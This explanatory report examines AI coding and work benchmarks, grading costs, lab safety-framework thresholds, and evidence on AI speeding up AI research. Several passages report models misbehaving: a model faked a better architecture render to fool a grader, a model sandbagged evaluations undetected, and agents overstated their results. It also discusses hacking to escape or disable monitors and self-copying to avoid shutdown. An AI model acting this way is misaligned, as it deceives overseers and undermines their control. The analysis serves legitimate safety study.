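| Range | 44 occupations | 23 of Upwork's 64 categories |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 28.9 hours (median 11.5) |
| Value of a task | Estimated from hours and wages | Average $633, median $200 |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Later best score | Above 70% (May 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

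The later GDPval figure comes from *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which considers GDPval close to saturation. OpenAI did not include GDPval in its September results for GPT-6 Astra, but it reported 41.4% on AutomationBench, another test of professional work, up from 18.1% for its previous model. The launch page lists seven measures under professional work and six under coding, so at least one leading developer now reports on much besides software.

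*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports Remote Labor Index scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Import AI had reported 16.1% for Fable 5 in early July. When the index launched, the best agent earned $1,720 of the $143,991 on offer, according to Tech Brew (2025). That was 1.2% of the money for completing 2.5% of the projects, so those projects were cheaper than average. But 2.5% is only about six projects, too few to show that price predicts success.

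The Center also found that the time people had taken on a project did not predict whether models would succeed at it, so it decided against calculating time horizons.

The tasks in both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index were chosen for their economic value, yet the best scores are above 70% on GDPval and about 16% on the Remote Labor Index. Choosing tasks by economic value evidently leaves many other decisions to a benchmark's builders. GDPval's tasks are shorter and, according to Mazeika and colleagues, involve activities common to many professions, such as writing and web research. The Remote Labor Index requires finished projects, many of them visual, that a client would pay for.

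Neither benchmark covers whole jobs. GDPval's instructions supply the full context, and its builders excluded tasks that depend on talking to other people, on proprietary software or on extensive unwritten knowledge. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, found that GDPval also grades only part of what the work requires. One task, for example, is graded on a document for managing a grant, but not on the sign-off and filing that the wider process needs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both benchmarks to be accompanied by real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could take over a profession.

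Convenience affected these benchmarks too. Mazeika and colleagues intended their test to be broader than software, but they left out back-end development, the programming of the servers behind a website or app, which is a large part of software. Evaluators could not easily assess it on their web-based platform. They also dropped search engine optimisation because the results take time to appear.

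Li and colleagues object to using economic value as the criterion. They think it leads benchmark builders to ask which workers AI could replace rather than which tasks workers would like to hand over. Their benchmark, JobBench, therefore draws its 130 tasks from a survey of more than 1,500 workers. Reporters most wanted help checking facts against source material, whereas GDPval's example for reporters is editing an article from sources already gathered. Economic value still affected the selection of occupations, because Li and colleagues ranked them by total wages after removing those whose workers did not want much automation. The best agent scored 45.9% on JobBench's harder tasks.

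### What it costs to grade other work

Software has its clearest advantage in grading. For the main GDPval results, three experts graded each of a model's three attempts at each of 220 tasks, making 1,980 comparisons that each took more than an hour. Even at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour, that would cost over $66,000 per model, and experienced professionals usually earn more. Grading all seven models in the original study would have taken about 14,000 hours.

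Evaluators still disagree despite this effort. GDPval's experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The Remote Labor Index's evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but almost all the work failed, and even two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

AI graders are far cheaper. Li and colleagues spent $38 to $46 to grade a full run of JobBench with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.50 to $2 with a smaller model, and the two gave nearly the same scores. This suggests the smaller model can replace the more expensive one, but it doesn't show that either would agree with an expert. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with experts 66% of the time, not far below the rate at which experts agreed with each other, but OpenAI does not consider it a full substitute for them.

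The Center for AI Safety found a more serious problem when it adjusted an AI judge to match human evaluations of earlier models, then tried it on two newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of a bathroom, then used an image generator to make a convincing picture of a much better one. To catch this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, and current models are weak at operating the software needed to do this. The judge ranked the models correctly, so it could help track relative progress.

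The Center allowed up to $150 per project to run Fable 5 and up to $50 for each of the other two models. If Fable 5 had used its whole budget every time, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, more than the average of $633 that freelancers charged per project. Most runs finished below the limit, so the actual cost was lower, but that excludes the cost of checking which projects were acceptable.

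Few research groups could pay for 1,980 expert comparisons for every new model. This cost supports premise 1, about cheap automatic grading, but not the argument from economic value.

### Software that does other work

Software's economic value justifies including it in any broad measure of AI, but not excluding other work. Computing occupations earn about 5.8% of total pay, compared with about 14.9% for management. Agents can't do physical work, so it may be fairer to count only digital occupations. But even then, computing's pay is equal to about a fifth of the $3 trillion earned by GDPval's 44 occupations, well below its 45% share of the benchmark examples.

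Defenders of the focus on software can reply that programmers' wages don't measure most of the work software does. Suppose an AI agent writes a program to match a company's invoices to its payments, a task the company's accountants used to do by hand. If similar programs did a tenth of the work of the country's 1.45 million accountants and auditors, they would do work that now costs about $14 billion a year in wages. Software developers' pay would not include any of that amount. On this view, an AI that is excellent at programming could affect almost any office job, and coding benchmarks would give early notice of those effects.

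The Carnegie Mellon and Stanford researchers accept that software skill could speed up other kinds of work, but say that general software benchmarks miss much of what is specific to each field. DeepLearning.AI's article is more favourable, calling software engineering in some ways "an incubator" for using agents in other fields. The Bureau's statistics can't show how large the effect is, because they record what employers pay programmers, not what other workers do with the programs.

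The reply is plausible, but writing the program is only one step in automating a job. For the invoices, someone also has to know which mismatches matter, notice that one supplier trades under two names, and check the results against the accounts. A coding benchmark usually supplies this kind of knowledge in its instructions and tests. Companies have been able to hire programmers for decades, yet much office work is still manual. Cheap code could change a lot where the cost of programming was the obstacle, but it will change much less where the obstacle was knowing exactly what the program should do.

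The Remote Labor Index partly tests the reply. The Center for AI Safety ran the models in Claude Code and Codex CLI, coding agents that software developers use, on a computer with more than 30 professional applications. The models could write programs for any part of a project. Fable 5, which scores 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, produced acceptable work on only 15.8% of the projects.

That result does not refute the reply, because each agent had at most 24 hours and made something for a single client. A company can pay for a program once and use it thousands of times. A better test would have agents build tools for accountants or architects, then measure how many hours those workers saved over the following months.

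## Why software skill is treated as a warning sign for AI research

AI research, the subject of premise 4 in the case for software tasks, is one kind of work that better software skill could speed up. METR and the leading AI companies worry about that speedup far more than about the automation of accounting or law. The argument for treating software skill as a warning sign has three steps.

1. AI researchers do most of their work through code.
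2. An AI system that does this work well can speed up AI research.
3. Faster research could outrun the safeguards and oversight that keep AI systems under control.

Conclusion: rising software skill is an early warning of dangerously fast AI progress.

### From code to faster research

Suppose a researcher thinks a small change to the training process would produce a better language model. Every step after that idea involves programming. The researcher writes the change into the training code, tries it on a small model, finds out why the first run crashed and compares the results with an unmodified model's. If the gain is real, someone has to make the new code run efficiently on thousands of chips. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives particular weight to debugging, because a bug in an experiment wastes computing power and delays the answer. OpenAI expects skill at debugging to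 be an early sign of wider research ability.

Research also takes a great deal of computing power and research judgment, meaning skill at choosing what to work on and at reading ambiguous results, so two companies with equally good programmers can progress at very different speeds. This is compatible with the first step, which requires only that researchers can't get far without code, but it is a stronger objection to the second step.

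If coding takes half the time of a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 55% as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Even if coding took no time, the project would only be twice as fast. The other half goes to waiting for training runs, discussing results and deciding what to try next.

One reply is that software skill can shorten some of the waiting too. A more efficient training script needs less computing power for the same experiment, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. They may also try ideas that previously weren't worth programming. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a summary of a METR pilot study, reports that some economic models predict many years of progress compressed into months once agents automate AI research, though those models assume much more than good programming. METR estimates that Anthropic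 now develops AI about twice as fast as it did a year ago, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

### Whether oversight can keep up

The third step is that new capabilities and risks could emerge too quickly for existing oversight practices to identify and reduce them, a concern raised in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). One of those risks is losing control of the AI system itself.

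Oversight by outside reviewers can be slow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, assessed the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. OpenAI's example of dangerously fast progress is a new generation of models every four weeks. At that rate, a review with the same 16-week delay would be four generations behind when it was published.

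Faster AI research could also produce better safeguards. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It says this will let monitoring, alignment and security scale with the models' abilities.

This is a serious reply, but so far safeguards have also taken time and computing power that a company in a hurry might not want to spend. In August, OpenAI said that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models did. Relying on AI for oversight also makes the results harder to trust. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that AI systems might one day do much of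 the analysis behind a risk assessment, and that people would then have to consider whether those systems had manipulated the evidence.

A warning also helps only if someone acts on it. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore publishes recommendations for the whole industry but does not promise to follow them if others don't. Companies do sometimes act alone, as OpenAI did when it slowed down, but its reasons were a security incident and its new model's skill at hacking, not evidence of runaway research.

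### Web pages and transformers

Everyday programming and scientific invention may be different skills. *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, a 2025 essay, says that software engineering ranges from "making a webpage" to "inventing transformers", the 2017 design behind nearly all of today's language models. The essay doubts that anyone can know how much closer progress at simple programming brings AI to work of that kind. It compares METR's forecasts to using Paleolithic canoeing records to predict when people would reach the Moon.

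According to the essay, writing an automatic test for a benchmark problem requires knowing in advance what a solution must do. Problems that meet this requirement tend to be easier because their solutions usually lie closer to what people already know.

The transformer only partly fits this description. Its inventors could measure its success automatically, by how well it translated between languages, but no test could have shown them where to look for a better design. An AI system that could run thousands of experiments might find some improvements by trial and error, but it would still need a way to choose among far more possible designs than it could train.

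In the comments, one reader defended METR's trend as an empirical regularity, like the scaling laws that relate a model's prediction error to the computing power used to train it. Those laws are useful even though nobody has derived them from first principles. The essay's author replied that scaling laws have more evidence behind them, and that their implications for the arrival of transformative AI are unclear too.

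A better reply is that AI research can speed up without another breakthrough like the transformer. Much of the work consists of small gains from faster code, cleaner data and better training settings, and an AI that is good at finding these could have a large effect even if it never had an original idea. The objection about originality is therefore strongest against predictions of years of progress in a few months, because that much progress would probably exhaust the small gains. It is much weaker against predictions that the current pace will double. Tests of research judgment address the objection more directly than any coding score does.

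### What low and high scores show

The essay accepts that simple tasks can provide evidence about what AI systems can't do yet. If a model often fails because it can't control a cursor, it probably can't redesign itself either. But the essay argues that later success with the cursor is weak evidence of when models will be able to improve themselves.

If software skill is necessary for automating AI research, a low score rules the danger out. For a high score to show that the danger is present, software skill would also have to be sufficient. The objections about judgment, computing power and invention are all reasons to think it is not sufficient.

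A made-up example shows what happens as scores rise. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model could automate AI research, and that any such model would certainly pass a particular coding test. If the model fails, the chance drops to zero. If it passes, the new estimate depends on how many harmless models would pass as well:

chance of danger after a pass = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × share of harmless models that pass)

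If 10% of harmless models pass, the estimate rises to about 53%, but if 90% of them pass, it rises only to 11%. When nearly every new model passes a test, the results can no longer reassure anyone, but a pass isn't much reason for alarm either.

Many coding tests have reached this point. According to the essay, METR had suggested that substantially automating AI research might require a time horizon of tens of hours. That figure was reasonably reassuring in 2025, when the best models managed an hour or two. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, so it is no longer reassuring, although reaching it doesn't mean that any of them can automate research.

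Even a low score rules out the danger only if it reflects the model's real ability. A model might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, it found the model could underperform in evaluations without being detected. Testers can also fail to bring out what a model can do. In a 2024 entry in its record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as giving a model several attempts and keeping the best.

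The test also has to be easier than the dangerous work, because a model that can't do a researcher's whole job may still make researchers much faster. In its review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might accelerate research before fully automating it.

### RE-Bench

METR released RE-Bench in 2024 to measure research engineering more directly than ordinary coding tests do. Its tasks include repairing the scrambled language model described earlier, fine-tuning GPT-2 into a chatbot, and writing a faster kernel, a small program that runs directly on a graphics chip. Another task is to find the best settings for a large training run using only experiments on much smaller ones.

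Each task comes with a working but poor solution and a score that rises as the solution improves. METR put the scores on a common scale, with the starting solution at zero and a strong solution by its own staff at one. A continuous score suits research better than a pass mark because a researcher speeding up a training script can usually make it faster still.

METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts and compared them with AI agents given the same total time. The time could be split across several attempts, with only the best one counting. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

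Agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, which explains much of their early lead. One agent produced a faster kernel than any of the experts. But people made better use of additional hours. In 2024, this was a good reason to think that agents could help with research but not carry it out over long periods.

That is a much weaker reason now that models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the kind of work that makes up much of RE-Bench. Developers have also built new tests. In one of OpenAI's, an agent with a single graphics chip must cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set standard. The score is the share of the original time saved. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, but OpenAI cautions that doing well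 on the test doesn't show that a model can design and run training at the largest scale.

RE-Bench has the same limitation. It specifies for people and agents what to improve and how to measure it, so a perfect score would not show whether an agent could decide which problem was worth working on for eight hours.

### Thresholds in the companies' safety policies

The major developers include this argument in their frontier safety frameworks, published policies that tie safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. The entry for Google DeepMind describes the 2025 version of its framework.

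| Developer and level | What counts as reaching it | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until adequate safeguards are specified |
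| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Stronger security, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests and outside review |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has substantially sped up AI progress compared with historical rates | Stronger security |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can fully do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Stronger security still |

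Each of these levels describes an effect on research, not a coding score, and the developers use software tests as evidence of how close a model is to having that effect.

OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra's capacity for self-improvement with five tests: debugging, writing kernels, speeding up training, improving an existing model and solving data science problems. The debugging test uses 41 bugs from OpenAI's own experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 out of 41, which was below the score that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability.

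OpenAI had already replaced two older tests, one because it was close to saturation and the other because some of its problems were impossible to solve under test conditions. The same faults led the company to abandon two public coding benchmarks.

One criterion for the Critical level, a sustained speedup in progress, can be confirmed only after the speedup has begun, and better tests would not fix this. If progress ran at five times its 2024 speed and OpenAI took three months to confirm that the change was sustained, the company would by then have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and relies on the other criterion, a superhuman research scientist, for earlier warning. But *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on a discussion forum, objects that the framework doesn't explain how to tell such a system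 from one that is superhuman only at narrow tasks. It also points out that no outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5 for self-improvement, whereas several tested it for biological and cyber risks.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. By August, after the security incident and early results from Astra, it said it would revise the framework to cover both training and deployment more fully and to reflect what future models could do.

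Anthropic's threshold applies to research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons as well as AI, but for now the company tests models only on AI research. One reason it gives is that fast progress in AI could quickly bring on all the other dangers. The other is that AI research is probably where current models are strongest and where their abilities are easier to assess. If models are strongest at AI research, a model that can't automate it is unlikely to automate research in other fields.

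In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company and therefore posed very little risk of automating research in any field. But the model had already saturated most of the relevant tests. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. Also in February, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for entry-level research was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

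Later in February, Anthropic rewrote the policy and defined acceleration by the pace of AI progress. Some readers thought this meant doubling researchers' productivity, so in April the company clarified that it meant doubling the pace of progress in overall AI capabilities, a higher bar. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold gain in the efficiency of training methods, for a ninefold improvement. Doubling that pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement. If automation doubled only the pace of progress in training methods, the improvement would be 3 × 3², or 27-fold, which is one and a half times the normal pace because 27 is 9 to the power of 1.5.

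According to a news report carried by Webull, even Anthropic's most concrete tests had begun to saturate by the time of its August Risk Report. Anthropic still believed that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two, but it was less confident than before. METR agreed in November that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

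Five days after that review, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold for doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on observations of current ones. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, while calling that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress. In early December, Anthropic's policy page still listed the July version as current, so the company had not changed the definition to fit the announcement.

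Software tests were most useful to Anthropic while its models were failing them. Once the models began to pass, the company had to turn to staff surveys, measurements of its own progress and forecasts, all of which are harder for outsiders to check than a test score. The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR considered most informative, because Anthropic removed it.

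Anthropic has also started to treat its customers' research as a possible source of risk. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company as saying it added safeguards related to developing advanced language models because it was concerned about speeding up AI development as a whole.

Google DeepMind's framework has two levels. One describes an observed effect, faster progress, and the other describes an ability, doing a research team's work. In 2025, the company used RE-Bench as evidence when it assessed its Gemini 2.5 models. It left out two of the seven tasks because they required internet access, which it did not allow the models for security reasons.

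### Cyberattacks and self-copying

Software skill also matters because it can be used to break into computer systems. An attacker typically has to find a flaw in unfamiliar code, write a program that exploits it and debug that program until it works, all of which take ordinary programming skills.

Cybersecurity tests measure danger much more directly than AI research tests do, because a working exploit is itself dangerous. In one evaluation, GPT-6 Astra found several unknown flaws in a well-protected operating system and within 12 hours had used one to gain unauthorized privileges. Astra was the first model that OpenAI classed as Critical for cybersecurity, although outside testers saw no successful attacks on their most heavily defended targets. Hacking skill could also make the other dangers harder to control, because a model could use it to escape its restricted environment or disable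 its monitors, which would weaken the safeguards against all of them.

The other danger is that a model could copy itself and keep running without permission. It would have to obtain the large files that contain it, move them to another computer, install the software they need and fix whatever breaks. It would also have to pay for computing power or steal it, and avoid being shut down, which may involve deceiving people as well as writing code. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists this danger as an area for research but does not set formal thresholds for it, as it does for cyberattacks and self-improvement.

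## How far coding skill has sped up AI research

People who treat software skill as a warning sign assume that better coding speeds up AI research. For years, outsiders could only argue about that assumption. In the autumn of 2026, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published measurements of their own research, and Anthropic let METR examine its internal data. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, but their models have not improved at nearly the same rate. Researchers also disagree about how much of the recent speed-up at Anthropic is due to AI.

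### How much faster coding helps

When coding takes half of a project's time, making it ten times faster speeds up the whole project only about 1.8 times. Computer scientists call the general rule behind this calculation Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the time that goes on coding, and s is the factor by which AI speeds up the coding.

| Coding's share of the time | Coding 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster |
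|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 |

If coding takes up half of research time (p = 0.5), increasing the coding speed-up s from 10 to 100 raises the overall speed-up only from 1.8 to 2.0. So coding scores could keep rising for years while research barely speeds up. Coding benchmarks also don't measure p, which matters more than s once s is large.

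The formula assumes, not quite accurately, that a researcher works on one thing at a time and keeps the same mix of tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes researchers running several agent sessions at once, so one experiment can move forward while another waits. The formula underestimates the speedup in that case, but overestimates it if people have to spend time checking the agents' code.

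### Faster staff and faster progress

A company's researchers can get much faster without its models improving at the same rate. Code is the easiest output to count, and Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that the amount contributed per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times its earlier level, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". OpenAI also found that its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but expected overall progress to increase by less because research has many other bottlenecks.

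A better measure is labour uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies what the staff can do. Under the strict definition in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an uplift of four means that the company would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to lose them all and have every technical employee work four times as fast, in meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding. Anthropic had reported a fourfold gain in productivity, but Redwood Research thought an uplift of four by this definition was very unlikely.

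According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12 by November. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic. Staff estimates are weak evidence, and METR has cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Cotra therefore also estimated how large the uplift would have to be if AI had doubled the pace of progress.

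Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find methods that use it more efficiently. In an example from Anthropic's safety policy, each brings a threefold gain in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement overall. Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress, an 81-fold improvement, into one. If computing power still grows only threefold, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years' worth of gains from methods. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and assumes that methods must improve two to three times as fast as normal.

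Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays fixed, the rate of progress on methods rises with the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that the uplift would now have to be about ten, though it could be substantially more or less. The result depends on how much weight labour gets. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt in which progress rises with labour to the power of 0.55, which changes the range of four to nine to about 3.5 to 7.4.

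Under Amdahl's law, speeding up coding alone could have only a small effect. If coding takes half of researchers' time, even instant coding gives a labour uplift of only two. Methods would then improve 1.4 times as fast (the square root of two), and because methods supply half of normal progress, models would improve only about 1.2 times as fast overall. An uplift of ten would require AI to speed up at least 90% of everything researchers do. So if AI has doubled the pace of progress at a company, either it is helping with much more than what most people would call programming, or programming takes up nearly all of the research.

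### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed public evidence on the pace of progress inside a company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

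METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

The main public measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmark scores into one scale. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

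Including unreleased models also changes the result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised an estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

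Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed its estimates of how fast its methods were improving, details of possible bottlenecks, forecasts, and several intermediate measures. It said this information could help other developers move faster. METR also found that much of the removed evidence it had seen had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic sounded more certain about the speed-up in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said publicly in August that the speed-up had not reached a factor of two. In a private version of the report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but allowed that it might already have passed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

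The measure of progress is an index of benchmark scores. It can show that Anthropic's models are improving at an accelerating rate on tasks a benchmark can grade, but not whether the same is true of other tasks. If AI mostly helps researchers find improvements that a program can verify, the index will rise faster than the models' overall ability. Saturation could instead make the index rise too slowly, and METR says Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

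### Other reasons for the faster pace

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, suggests that coding agents had little to do with the faster improvement of Anthropic's models in late 2025. Epoch AI's index for the best models in the world began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Only OpenAI sped up at that time, and Anthropic's models sped up by about the same amount in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's change to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later.

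METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI assistance probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Its 80% estimate is for the present, and Anthropic removed the reasons for it. A one-time improvement in training should lead to a faster but steady pace, whereas help from AI should keep increasing the pace as the models improve, unless new ideas become harder to find at the same rate. Another year of scores would help distinguish between these two explanations.

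METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but experiments also need computing power. Tadepalli suggests that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong incentive to give them more computing power to test their additional ideas. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

The point also affects how far the acceleration could go. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that progress has doubled even though only labour, and not computing power, has grown faster. That would refute economists who expect a shortage of computing power to cancel most of the benefit of extra labour, although Davidson thinks the shortage could still do so later. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic increased its computing power for experiments, the doubling is much weaker evidence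 against those economists. METR did not verify how Anthropic divides its computing power, so the public evidence does not settle the question.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic's models have been improving faster, but much weaker evidence about why. METR's 80% is an informed guess by people who saw more than their critics did. The objections show that the published numbers alone would also fit a much smaller contribution from AI.

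### Most of the code and no speed-up

Google DeepMind published its own assessment in October with the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but the company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

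Amdahl's law would predict this if coding was not the main bottleneck. People also still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. An AI that writes nearly every line saves little time if an engineer has to decide what each change should do and check it.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's senior executives, has since described the situation differently. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The situation may have changed since October, or he may have meant that AI helps a great deal with work that would have gone just as fast without it. A company's trend can stay steady while AI does more of the work if other sources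 of progress are shrinking. The October finding deserves more weight for now because it rests on a measurement, but it covers the period before the latest models.

The difference between Anthropic and Google DeepMind is hard to interpret because each company has its own index, way of using agents and earlier pace to compare against. But the difference shows that a lab doesn't always speed up once AI writes most of its code.

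### Agents with a research problem

Another way to test the link is to give agents a research problem. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

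Fable 5 had scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, so a model can score near the top of a well-known coding benchmark and still make almost no progress on a problem like this. One problem is a small sample, and a model might do better on another. But the models' reports also overstated their results. A company that let agents run its research would need people to check the agents' claims, which would use up some of the time the agents had saved.

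Epoch AI also tested two newer models whose training had already covered the human method. They did better but still did not fully solve the problem. Their results are weaker evidence about the ability to invent, because the models could start from that method. Contamination affects research tests at least as badly as coding tests. Once people publish a discovery, a test based on it works only for models trained before then, so Epoch AI would need another recent discovery to test the next generation.

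*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) avoided this problem by using two research questions whose human answers were unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are again very few, and researchers may judge rival work on their own question harshly. Still, the study is unusual in separating programming ability from the ability to do good research, which coding benchmarks tend to merge.

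Kinniment and colleagues included tasks of this sort in METR's November update. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Philosophy has little to do with training a language model, but judging an argument is like many research decisions in that no program can check whether it was done well.

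These results fit how developers train their models, since reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is vague or takes months to become clear, as when choosing a research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short. Most research ideas come to nothing, so the models' failure at designing evaluations is less damaging if a researcher's own first proposals would also often fail.

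Some research judgment seems easier to automate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. That task is narrower than coming up with an idea, and its answer can be checked. How easily work can be automated may therefore depend more on whether developers can train AI systems on it than on whether it involves coding or judgment.

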